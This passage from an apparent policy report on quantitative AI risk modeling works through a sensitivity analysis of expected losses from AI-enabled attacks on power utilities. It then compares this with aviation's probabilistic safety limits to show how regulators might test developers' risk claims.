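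The risk model can then show which estimate to improve. A safeguard that costs $40 million and halves the risk pays for itself if the expected loss is above $80 million. Suppose the government already knows three of the factors to better than a factor of three, and lowers each in turn to the bottom of its range:

| Factor | Central value | Possible error | Expected loss at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
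| Groups | 10 | 1.5 times | $133 million |
| Attempts per group | 2 | 2 times | $100 million |
| Chance of success | 1% | 3 times | $67 million |
| Damage | $1 billion | 2 times | $100 million |

The chance of success is the only factor that could by itself reverse the decision on whether to buy the safeguard, so the government should fund realistic exercises at utilities before it funds more intelligence on the number of groups. If the exercises showed a 2 per cent chance, to within a factor of 1.5, the expected loss would be $400 million. Independent errors in all four factors would give a range of roughly $130 million to $1.2 billion, and the safeguard would be worth buying even at the low end.

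Some regulators already set limits as probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can support a claim to meet this limit by testing parts and combining the results, and airlines add millions of flight hours of evidence every year. A regulator could set a similar limit for AI-enabled attacks on the grid, but could not use present risk models to determine whether an AI model met it. The regulator could still use them to find the assumptions behind a developer's claim to meet the limit, such as an untested assumption that no more than ten groups would attempt an attack.
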